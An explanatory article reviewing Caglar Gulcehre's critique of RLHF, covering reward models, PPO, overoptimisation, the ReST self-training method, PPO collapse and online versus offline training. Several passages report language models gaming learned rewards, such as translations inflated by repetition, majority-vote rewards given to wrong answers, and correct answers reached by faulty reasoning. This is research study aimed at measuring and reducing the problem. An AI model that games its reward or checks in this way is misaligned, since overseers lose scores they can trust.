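# Caglar Gulcehre on the limits of RLHF for aligning language models

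## How RLHF works and which weaknesses Gulcehre names

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any response, and the language model is then trained to write responses that score highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this procedure in 2022, and university lectures on RLHF still teach it.

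The computer scientist Caglar Gulcehre earned a doctorate under Yoshua Bengio at Mila in Montreal and joined DeepMind in 2017. EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, later hired Gulcehre from DeepMind as an assistant professor, and Gulcehre now leads its CLAIRE laboratory. Much of Gulcehre's earlier work was on offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from records of past behaviour without trying new actions. Gulcehre lists papers applying it to Atari games and StarCraft II.

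Gulcehre and various co-authors object that a language model can exploit a learned score, that training on constantly generated new samples takes a lot of compute and is sometimes unstable, and that a preference between two responses contains less information than a score for each. These criticisms are mostly about how RLHF optimises a model, not its use of human judgements. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) call their own alternative "an RLHF algorithm".

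### From imitation to a learned reward

A freshly pretrained language model only continues text. It will answer a maths question if the answer is a likely continuation, and it will continue a malicious prompt just as readily. In the EPFL lecture *Human-AI Alignment*, Gulcehre describes three steps for turning such a model into an assistant.

The first step is instruction fine-tuning, in which developers rewrite every task as a written instruction with a written answer and train the model to reproduce the answer. Reinforcement learning researchers call this behaviour cloning, and Gulcehre warns that a model trained only to copy an expert cannot do better than that expert. Copying also assumes that each instruction has a single correct answer. That is true of "2 + 3", but there are countless good ways to write Gulcehre's other example, a letter from Santa Claus gently explaining to a five-year-old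 boy that Santa is not real. Using one letter as the target treats all the other good ones as mistakes.

Comparison gets round the difficulty. Few people could write the ideal letter, but most could say which of two letters is kinder. So in the second step people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the lecture's example the prompt asks for the moon landing in a few sentences for a six-year-old; one response tells of people who went up and sent back pictures, while the other recites facts about the Moon as a natural satellite. A reward model then learns to predict such choices. (Gulcehre concedes that comparisons may be of little use where a clear answer exists. Nobody needs a vote on whether 2 + 3 is 5 or 4.)

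To turn choices into scores, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the reward model gives the first response a 2 and the second a 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the first about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 raises this to 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the response the person chose. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second.

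Only gaps count here. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, so a raw reward means nothing on its own.

### Training the policy

The third step treats the language model as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward minus β times KL:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely produces. The weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference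 model.

A toy case shows the role of β. Suppose only two responses exist, the reference model produces each half the time, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. It produces the higher-scoring response 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and 99.995% with β = 0.1. If the 1 was a mistake and that response is bad, the policy still produces it most of the time, and almost always at β = 0.1, because nothing in the objective distinguishes a good response from an overrated one.

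In *Alignment and RL for LLMs*, a 2025 EPFL lecture, Caglar Gulcehre and Volkan Cevher derive this solution. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works through the same algebra in reverse, which lets it train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so training has to use samples. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the standard algorithm. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of choices that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. A learned value function supplies the expectation. PPO also limits each update by clipping the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one. With a band of 20%, for instance, a token that started at 0.10 adds nothing more to the objective once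 it passes 0.12. Gulcehre and Cevher explain that PPO limits updates because the same objective without a constraint has "unstable learning dynamics".

The clip and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves. The clip keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model throughout the run.

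### Online and offline training

PPO is an online method. Each update changes the policy and makes earlier samples stale, so the policy must repeatedly generate new responses for the reward model to score. Gulcehre and colleagues point out that this becomes a real limit as the policy and reward model grow.

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, which is collected once and can be reused many times. Gulcehre and colleagues say offline methods are "less prone to reward hacking". The reason seems to be a result they report elsewhere in the paper, that the reward models they tested generalised worse as the policy moved away from the model that had produced the data. In online training, the policy keeps generating new responses as it moves away. But if a fixed set holds few good responses, the policy has little to learn from, and Gulcehre and colleagues acknowledge that the gain over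 plain supervised learning may then be small. In ReST, their compromise, the model generates a large batch of responses, the reward model filters them, and the model trains several times on those that pass before generating more.

### Overoptimization

Raising the reward model's score is useful only while real quality rises with it. Past some point, quality stalls or falls even as the score keeps rising, which is called reward-model overoptimization. Gulcehre and Cevher introduce it with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They then explain it using an experiment from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

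Studying the effect directly is expensive because measuring true quality at every stage of training would take an enormous number of human labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

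They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training of the policy: the model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The curves that fitted the gold score were

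best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b·ln d)

where a and b are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods. (Gao and colleagues write them α and β, but their β has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty.) Roughly, a measures how much real quality each unit of distance buys at the start, and b how quickly the proxy's errors eat it up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses, for a gain of 1.25. Picking from 60,000 brings the gain down to 1.16 while the proxy's score keeps climbing. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then tried it at 60,000, where it held, so this was a true prediction and not a curve drawn through points already on the page.

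Part of the shortfall is ordinary selection bias. Suppose the proxy's score equals true quality plus random noise, and the two have equal variance. Picking the top scorer then partly selects for favorable noise, so on average only half of the apparent gain is real. If this were the full explanation, true quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, and concluded that either the noise didn't fit these simple assumptions or something other than noise contributed.

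Two of their results matter for Gulcehre's argument. First, the KL penalty, the standard safeguard, did not measurably improve the gold score that a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, though they warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. Second, overoptimization also appeared under best-of-n, which involves no training of the policy, online or offline. This is a reason to doubt that changing the training method will cure the problem. A gentler method may slow the exploitation of a faulty reward model, but it does not correct the model's faults.

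The experiment is history by now: GPT-3-era models, noiseless labels, and a gold model that anyone would today call small. A recent sequel comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who asked how much the amount of preference data matters. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever is smaller sets the ceiling. When data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so raises the ceiling by about 41%. That is a poor return on a thousand times the labelling. It also follows that K should grow only as fast as log M, since a looser budget buys no further real gain and invites overoptimization.

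The proof treats the qualities of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve, which real text surely violates, so the experiment deserves more weight than the theorem. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gold score. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but linear and even square-root growth fitted far worse. The experiment used a model to score responses and optimised by selecting or reweighting samples. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work. The limit is better measured than it was in 2022, but it remains, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind looks like a slow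 way to raise it.

### The sources of Gulcehre's criticisms

Gulcehre makes the case in joint papers and lecture slides, which deserve different weights. The best-supported criticism is that policies exploit learned rewards. In the 2023 paper, Gulcehre and thirteen coauthors call learned reward models "an imperfect proxy of human preferences" and describe a translation experiment in which they suspected PPO of reward hacking. The 2025 lecture adds outside evidence from Gao and colleagues.

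The same paper also complains about how much compute online training needs, and the lecture repeats this as a reason to prefer ReST. The argument rests chiefly on how the online loop works, and it is persuasive. Yet Gulcehre and Cevher also teach two online algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, that do without PPO's value function, so some of the extra compute is specific to PPO rather than to online training in general. Gulcehre also has a stake in the comparison as an inventor of ReST, and both sets of slides include one titled "ReST is the Best!"

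The lecture's criticism of instability is weaker than it may sound, because the remark about unstable dynamics concerns an objective with no constraint, and PPO's clip is designed to supply one. The more serious criticism, from joint research at the CLAIRE laboratory in 2024, is that PPO can collapse even with the clip in place.

Gulcehre and Cevher's slides also list faults in DPO. It relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it may overfit when one response is always preferred. A 2025 paper Gulcehre co-wrote on Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) makes the broader objection that preference pairs discard how good each response was. QRPO learns from a separate score for each response.

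## Reinforced Self-Training and its test against PPO, 2023

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST, their alternative to PPO, on machine translation, where researchers already had well-tested models for scoring translations. They complained that online RLHF takes a lot of compute and is prone to reward hacking. Both complaints concern the optimiser, so ReST keeps the learned reward and replaces the procedure that trains the policy on it.

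### The Grow and Improve steps

ReST starts with a model trained on human translations with supervised learning. In a Grow step, this policy generates many candidate translations of each source sentence, and the reward model scores each candidate once. On the German–English task, the policy generated 100 candidates per sentence, about 16 million in all. The original human translations stay in the pool to keep the policy from drifting too far.

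An Improve step filters the pool and fine-tunes the policy on what is left. Training minimises

J(θ) = E[F(x, y; τ) · L(x, y; θ)]

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, x is the source sentence and y a translation. F is 1 if the reward is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. L is the training loss, and the one that worked best was the plain next-word loss of supervised learning. With that loss, an Improve step is simply imitation of the translations that scored well.

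The next Improve step raises the threshold and continues training the policy from the previous step. It uses a lower learning rate, because less data passes the threshold each time and language models quickly overfit small datasets. The policy generates a new pool of samples only after the final Improve step.

Suppose the pool holds four translations of one sentence, with scores of 0.62, 0.74, 0.86 and 0.96. A threshold of 0.7 removes the first and leaves three with an average of 0.85. Raising it to 0.8 leaves two, with an average of 0.91, and raising it to 0.9 leaves only the 0.96. The policy has then trained three times on a single round of generated and scored translations, with the best translation included in all three steps and the 0.74 only in the first. It never trained on the 0.62 translation, so it received no direct signal that this translation was poor, whereas PPO would have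 lowered the translation's probability.

Gulcehre and colleagues chose thresholds from 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and the first threshold always exceeded the pool's average score. With a single threshold for every sentence, a hard sentence may have no translation that passes, so they also tried keeping the top share of candidates for each sentence separately. The results were similar, and gains became small once the cut-off passed the 90th percentile.

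At the first update after a Grow step, ReST's gradient from the sampled translations resembles the one an online method would use, with a pass-or-fail filter in place of the reward. Later updates reuse the same samples even though the policy has changed. Because the samples are fixed, developers can read them before training and look for signs of reward hacking.

### The comparison with PPO

The direct comparison used a very small translation model on IWSLT 2014, a German–English benchmark. The rewards below are on a scale of 0 to 100 and come from Metric X, the learned reward model that ReST trained against.

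| Training | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 70.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 million |

(The 16 million beside the supervised model looks like a slip, since that model trains on no generated samples.)

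ReST gained 6.9 points over the supervised model with two-thirds as many samples as PPO, which gained 0.7. ReST's score of 83.1 took a third more samples than PPO used. Sampling is only part of the compute, though, because each Improve step also ran for 500,000 gradient steps. The comparison doesn't report total compute.

PPO's policy also lost nearly 8 points of BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference, while ReST's BLEU did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues took the drop as a sign of possible reward hacking. But a policy that exploits a reward model should score well with it, and PPO's policy gained less than a point in reward, so the drop looks at least as much like the result of a training run that went wrong.

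*MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (Donato, Yu and colleagues, 2022), the source of the PPO setup, gives some support to that suspicion. The researchers found that PPO's performance dropped catastrophically during training on every dataset they examined. They blamed the way PPO scaled rewards. It compared each translation with the average of a batch that mixed easy and hard sentences, so even relatively good translations of hard sentences mostly received negative rewards. Their own method, MAD, is also online but compares translations of the same sentence with one another, and it showed no such collapse. When both methods trained directly on BLEU for the same German–English task, MAD reached 32.1 and PPO 31.0.

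Donato and colleagues give a PPO objective with clipping but no KL penalty. If Gulcehre and colleagues used it unchanged, their PPO run lacked a safeguard that most RLHF systems include.

A fall in BLEU would not prove reward hacking, because a good translation can differ from the reference. When Donato and colleagues used MAD to train a policy on BLEURT, another learned measure of quality, it finished at 29.5 BLEU, slightly below the supervised model's 30.1. The PPO policy's drop of nearly 8 points is much larger, so something clearly went wrong with that policy. The experiment shows that ReST beat one PPO configuration on one small task, which is little evidence about online training in general.

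### What human raters preferred

Gulcehre and colleagues also showed human raters source sentences, each with two translations, one from the supervised model and one from a ReST variant, and asked them to score each translation from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant beat the supervised model by a clear margin. They did not include PPO in this test, so the claim that ReST beats PPO is based only on automatic scores.

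The raters and the reward model ranked the variants differently. Raters preferred the output after one Grow step, although a second raised rewards further. So the 83.1 in the table, the most impressive number in the paper, comes from a variant that the raters did not favour.

Gulcehre and colleagues blame the reward model's weaker generalisation far from the original policy, since each Grow or Improve step can take the policy further away. They also found that scores varied widely for translations that people rated 3 or lower, perhaps because the reward model had learned mostly from good translations. Repeating a sentence sometimes raised its score, whatever the quality of the original. Metric X scored translations without a human reference, which let it reward translations that were better than the reference but made it easier to exploit.

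This weakens the claim that offline methods are less prone to reward hacking. A fixed pool does limit what the policy can exploit, and ReST's steady BLEU score is some evidence of that, but the filter favours overrated translations. If the reward model gives a clumsy, repetitive translation a score of 0.97, that translation passes every threshold up to 0.95, and the policy learns to imitate it. A second Grow step then samples from the policy trained on that mistake.

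As a remedy, Gulcehre and colleagues suggested that future work collect human judgements of the latest policy's outputs between Grow steps and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, have since tested the idea in simulation, with PPO as the optimiser. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. In each of four rounds, it labelled new responses from a policy with 410 million parameters, and they trained a much smaller reward model on these labels.

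Repeating the process helped. After one round, the policies that had moved furthest from the starting model scored below zero with the simulated labeller, while comparable policies stayed above zero after four rounds. Training the reward model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest batch. But the gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every design that Wolf and colleagues tried.

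They found that restarting each round from the supervised model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model. This is their most awkward result for ReST, which continues from its latest policy. ReST uses a filter instead of PPO, so the result may not carry over, but restarting would be sensible to try first.

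### The trouble with value functions

ReST could have used a more elaborate method than imitation in its Improve steps. A slide headed "What did not work?" in Gulcehre and Cevher's 2025 lecture gives value functions as the main answer. These functions predict the eventual reward from a partly written text. One kind, the Q-function, assigns a value to every possible next token.

They give four reasons for the difficulty:

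- The translation models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a Q-function must compare 32,000 options at every position.
- The reward arrives only when the text is complete, which makes it hard to tell which tokens earned it.
- Neural networks can produce runaway value estimates when they learn from another policy's data and update their guesses from other guesses. Reinforcement learning researchers call this combination the deadly triad.
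- Adding a token to a text always has the same result, so there is no chance in the environment for a value function to average over, and less to gain over imitation.

The 2023 experiments support this. Q-learning did worse than plain supervised learning, even when it started from the supervised model. Decision transformers, which learn to produce text for a requested level of reward, also brought no notable gain. Simpler value functions, which score the text so far rather than each next token, ranked the training examples almost exactly as the reward model did. So fitting known examples was easy, and the difficulty Gulcehre and Cevher describe is generalising to new text.

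Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement-learning losses "are not necessary". This fits the reward scores, where imitation did best, but it fits the human ratings less well. One ReST variant that did well with raters used B-VMPO, a loss that combines a learned value function with a KL penalty. The researchers credit both features with preventing the policy from overfitting the reward model. Since the variant had both, it is unclear which one helped, but a loss that leads to lower reward-model scores may still be better by human judgment.

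### Did Llama 3.1 use ReST?

Another slide in the lecture states that "llama 3.1 is using ReST for alignment". Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a related but different method. For each prompt, the latest model generated between 10 and 30 responses, the reward model selected the best, and Meta fine-tuned a model on the selected responses together with other data. This resembles ReST, but it has no rising thresholds or repeated Improve steps on one pool of responses, and in each round Meta then trained the model with DPO.

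Meta ran six rounds and collected new human preferences in each, a remedy that the ReST experiments did not include. Llama 3.1's method is in the same family as ReST, but Meta credits the selection step to 2022 work by Yuntao Bai and colleagues and does not list the ReST paper in its references.

Meta's choice lends some support to Gulcehre's complaint about compute. Its researchers tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. They also found a limit to self-training, as training the largest model on code it had written did not help and could make it worse. The model improved once they ran the code, returned the errors to it for correction, and kept only the dialogues that passed every check.

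### ReST with checked answers

ReST-EM, a method from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to the whole of ReST. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) dropped the learned reward and used problems whose answers a computer can check. The method samples 32 solutions to each maths problem or 64 to each coding problem. It keeps up to ten per problem that reach the known answer or pass the tests, and fine-tunes on them. It doesn't need rising thresholds because each solution is scored only as right or wrong.

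The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for raising a probability that is hard to maximise directly. Here that is the probability that the model p solves problem x. For any distribution q over solutions y,

log P(correct | x) ≥ E_q[log P(correct | x, y)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The expectation step maximises the right-hand side by setting q to the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, q makes each correct solution five times as likely and gives each wrong one zero probability. The maximisation step then trains the model to match q. Neither step, done exactly, can lower the right-hand side. But this guarantee covers only the training problems, and a model could satisfy it by memorising their solutions.

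ReST-EM also differs from ReST by adding no human-written solutions to the pool and by fine-tuning the original base model in every round instead of the latest model. In a direct test on coding problems, restarting from the base model did about as well as continuing from the latest one, and it did much better on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark. Wolf and colleagues later found a similar advantage with learned rewards.

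On the maths benchmark MATH, ReST-EM raised the test accuracy of two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model by about 6 percentage points each, more than training on human solutions did. The model's own solutions still worked better when Singh and colleagues allowed only one solution per problem on the same 5,000 or so problems, so the advantage was not due only to having more solutions to learn from.

More rounds helped only a little on MATH. The larger model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On the coding benchmark APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made test results worse even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

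So checking answers doesn't make repeated training safe, although it gives a policy much less to exploit. It can also let bad reasoning through. In early trials, when the researchers showed the model the right answer and asked for a derivation, it produced many more solutions that reached the answer by faulty steps. The method is also little help with tasks that have no answer key, such as the Santa letter or a translation.

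### Repeated self-training since 2025

Simple filtering remains competitive where answers can be checked. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares PPO and GRPO with RAFT, a method that Gulcehre and colleagues describe as ReST with one Improve step per Grow step. RAFT came close to both on reasoning tasks. GRPO's main advantage came from discarding prompts on which every response was wrong, which filtering also does.

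Repeating the loop is riskier. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), a single model trained on its own maths solutions stopped improving after one round and then declined, as its responses became less varied. A group of specialised models kept improving for five rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports a similar decline for R-Zero, a method in which a model also generates the training problems. R-Zero's average maths score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, while the score of a version that penalised repetitive problems rose throughout, to 52.6.

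*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to ordinary filtering, which reinforces the approaches a model already prefers. For example, a model might use method A on 80% of attempts and be right half the time, and use method B on the other 20% and be right a quarter of the time. Method A then supplies 89% of the correct solutions. If the model learns that mix and its success rates stay the same, method A supplies 94% in the next round, and method B keeps shrinking even if some problems need it.

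Collapse is not inevitable. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points out that training a model on exact, unfiltered samples of its own output produces an expected update of zero. In experiments with a single pass over such samples, output variety stayed level for five rounds. Where self-training did change the model, it changed its confidence far more than its knowledge, and developers can correct overall confidence afterwards. ReST cannot rely on the zero-update result, because its filter is meant to produce a nonzero update, but the human translations in its pool are another protection. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) lists mixing in real data among the remedies for collapse that researchers are now studying.

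Some newer methods use no outside checks. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) repeats generation, verification and training over several rounds, using a slowly updated copy of the model as the verifier. Other methods reward the answer that most of the model's responses give. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that this will work for as long as the majority is right more often than a single response, but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still calls the conditions for success "unsettled".

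*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of how majority agreement fails as a reward. A model with 3 billion parameters had trained on science questions with this reward. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its responses agreed, so they earned the full reward.

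## Instability in PPO and the dispute over offline training, 2024 to 2026

Majority voting failed on the sucrose problem because it rewarded a wrong answer, but PPO can fail even when the reward is right. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) showed this in *No Representation, No Trust*, using Atari games and MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy learns to move robot bodies. The rewards come directly from the game or simulator, so there is no reward model to exploit. Gulcehre is listed last among the paper's five authors, four of whom worked at EPFL.

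### How a PPO policy collapses

Instability in PPO begins with training data that keep changing. As a policy improves at a game, it reaches screens it has never seen, and the network must adapt to them. PPO also makes several passes over each batch of experience before collecting the next, which fits the network more tightly to data that will soon be out of date.

The last hidden layer of the policy network turns each screen into a list of numbers, called features, and the network chooses its action using only these. Feature rank is the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the features. If all 512 features rise and fall together, the rank is 1, and the policy can distinguish screens along only one direction.

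Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning. To measure it, Moalla and colleagues copied the policy at different stages of training, gave each copy the same amount of further training to imitate a freshly initialised network, and recorded the remaining error.

In every game and task, the signals entering the feature layer grew steadily larger. Feature rank then fell in five of six Atari games and seven of eight MuJoCo set-ups (four tasks, each with two types of neuron). Plasticity also declined, dropping sharply around the point where rank collapsed. More passes over each batch sped up the decline, and performance collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four MuJoCo tasks. On the Atari game Phoenix, PPO collapsed even without the extra passes when it was trained for longer with its standard settings.

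A collapsed Atari policy gives nearly equal probability to every action on every screen. Most of its feature neurons are dead, meaning they output zero whatever the input, so its choices depend on constants in the output layer. By then it has also lost the plasticity it needs to recover. On Phoenix, the value network's features still had a high rank when the policy collapsed, so the value network was not the cause.

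### Why the clip fails, and what PFO penalises

PPO's clip is meant to prevent such a drastic change, but it can fail because it works on one state at a time. Once an action's probability on a given screen reaches the limit, data from that screen stop pushing it further, but data from other screens can still move it. This does little harm when different screens have distinct features, but when the features collapse, an update for one screen changes the policy on all of them.

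Moalla and colleagues illustrate this with two states and a single working feature. Suppose the feature equals 1 in the first state and 3 in the second, and the policy starts with a 50% chance of choosing the better action in both. The clip allows a 10% relative rise, to 55%. The probability in the second state reaches 55% when the first is only at 51.7%. Data from the second state then stop contributing to the update, but data from the first keep changing the shared weights. By the time the first state reaches 55%, the second is at 64.6%, almost three times the rise that the clip was supposed to allow.

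In the real runs, probabilities also moved far outside the clipping limits when feature rank was very low. The two showed no clear relationship while the features were healthy, so the researchers limit their causal claim mainly to the period around collapse. They still recommend acting earlier, because the features deteriorate long before the score does.

Their remedy, Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), adds a penalty to PPO's training loss:

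c · E[Σ ‖φ_new(s) − φ_old(s)‖²]

Here φ(s) is the set of signals entering the feature layer in state s, "old" refers to the policy that collected the current batch, and c is the penalty's weight. PFO penalises changes in the network's internal features even if the action probabilities stay the same. It acts on the signals before they reach the neurons because a dead neuron passes back no gradient to revive it. Like the clip, but unlike RLHF's usual KL penalty, PFO compares the policy with the one that collected the current batch.

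With PFO, the collapses disappeared on Phoenix and NameThisGame, across 15 runs of each game. Feature rank rose, and the policy exceeded the clipping limits by less. This is good evidence that the features contribute to the collapses, since the researchers intervened on them directly. They chose the penalty's weight only to the nearest power of ten, so careful tuning doesn't explain the result.

### Does this happen in language models?

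The Atari and MuJoCo networks were small. The MuJoCo policies had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and none of the networks used Transformers or normalisation layers. A language model starts RLHF with features from pretraining, and a KL penalty usually holds it near its starting point. The study proves that PPO's clip can fail, but its results cannot be used to estimate how likely an RLHF run is to collapse.

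Part of the mechanism appears in language models. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) measured how similar in direction the features from different texts are, where 1 means identical, and found averages of 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B. With features this similar, rewarding a word in one context also tends to raise its probability in others. Tomihari uses this to explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident and their responses less varied. The same kind of interference seems to have a different result here than in the Atari policies, which ended up nearly random, but Tomihari did not test for a collapse in performance.

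Loss of plasticity can also occur with DPO. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train language models repeatedly on the same batches. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of neurons whose output barely varied rose from 7% to 59% over 200 steps, but in Qwen-2.5-3B it rose from 15% to 44% and then fell to 26%. In another test, they trained a Llama model 200 times on one small batch before giving it the rest of the data, and its maths performance never recovered.

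This complicates the argument that offline training is the stable choice, because offline training saves compute by reusing a fixed batch. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to move some of the model's weights halfway back to their initial values at regular intervals, while mixing in older data and some supervised learning. It raised average maths scores from 26.1 to 28.4 on Llama and from 37.1 to 39.9 on Qwen. But strengthening DPO's KL penalty, an ordinary safeguard, achieved most of that gain, with scores of 27.5 and 39.6.

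Newer work also casts doubt on feature rank as a warning sign. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, repeatedly fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the same eight examples. Its prediction error on unseen text ended up 75% higher than in a healthy run, yet one measure of rank nearly doubled. Too high a learning rate also damaged the model, but it lowered some measures of rank. These runs used supervised learning, but Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, saw rank rise under PPO when they doubled the number of passes per batch for a simulated walking robot, with no gain in reward. Moalla and colleagues had used extra passes to make rank collapse.

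In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that falling rank accompanied worse learning. Over four rounds of supervised tuning, their rank measure fell from 0.74 to 0.58, and the model's score after brief training on a new task fell from 71.0 to 60.7. The figures come from one unnamed model family, so the result deserves little weight. None of these experiments follows the whole sequence, from shifting data to lost rank to collapse, in a language model trained with PPO.

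### The case for online training

Online training may still produce better models than offline training, even if PPO is fragile. Two comparisons from 2024 found that it did, and both are more careful than ReST's test against a single PPO configuration.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept almost everything the same except the source of the responses. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the policy to favour the preferred response over the rejected one by a set margin. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset. The online version sampled new pairs from the current policy, and a preference model trained on that same dataset picked the better response in each pair. A separate "golden" preference model judged the results, much as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

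Across four datasets (summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat), the online policies generally did better than the offline ones at the same KL divergence from the starting model. They also peaked higher on every dataset, though by less on harmlessness and chat. This was despite an advantage for the offline version, since the researchers pooled its results over many settings and used only one setting for the online version.

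The result is surprising because the online method learns from no additional human judgements. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations. Neither the narrower range of responses in the offline data nor their lower quality convincingly explained the gap, and larger policies did not close it. Offline training made policies better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones.

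The offline method improved when its data came from a policy close to the starting model. This favours ReST, which trains on responses its own policy has just generated. The experiment is much stronger evidence against learning from another model's old responses than against generating responses in large batches. It also measured KL divergence rather than compute, so it doesn't address Gulcehre's complaint about the amount of compute required.

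Both versions eventually overoptimised, even though offline IPO does not use a reward model. Removing the reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimisation, because the policy can overfit the preference data directly.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, explain how this can happen with DPO. In their example, the reference model gives two responses a 50% chance each and never produces a third, and the only human judgement is that the first beats the second. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two, so a policy can minimise it by never producing the second. It may then give the first a 10% chance and the third 90%, although nobody has judged the third. PPO's KL penalty rules this out. Xu and colleagues also prove that any policy PPO could reach by exploiting the reward model would minimise DPO's loss too, as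 would some bad policies that PPO could not reach.

In "Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" (2024), PPO beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to programming. On the competition problems in CodeContest, a 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for DeepMind's earlier 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone. To perform this well, PPO needed large batches, rescaled advantages and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Weak PPO results elsewhere may partly reflect poor configurations, but this sensitivity to configuration gives some support to those who call PPO difficult.

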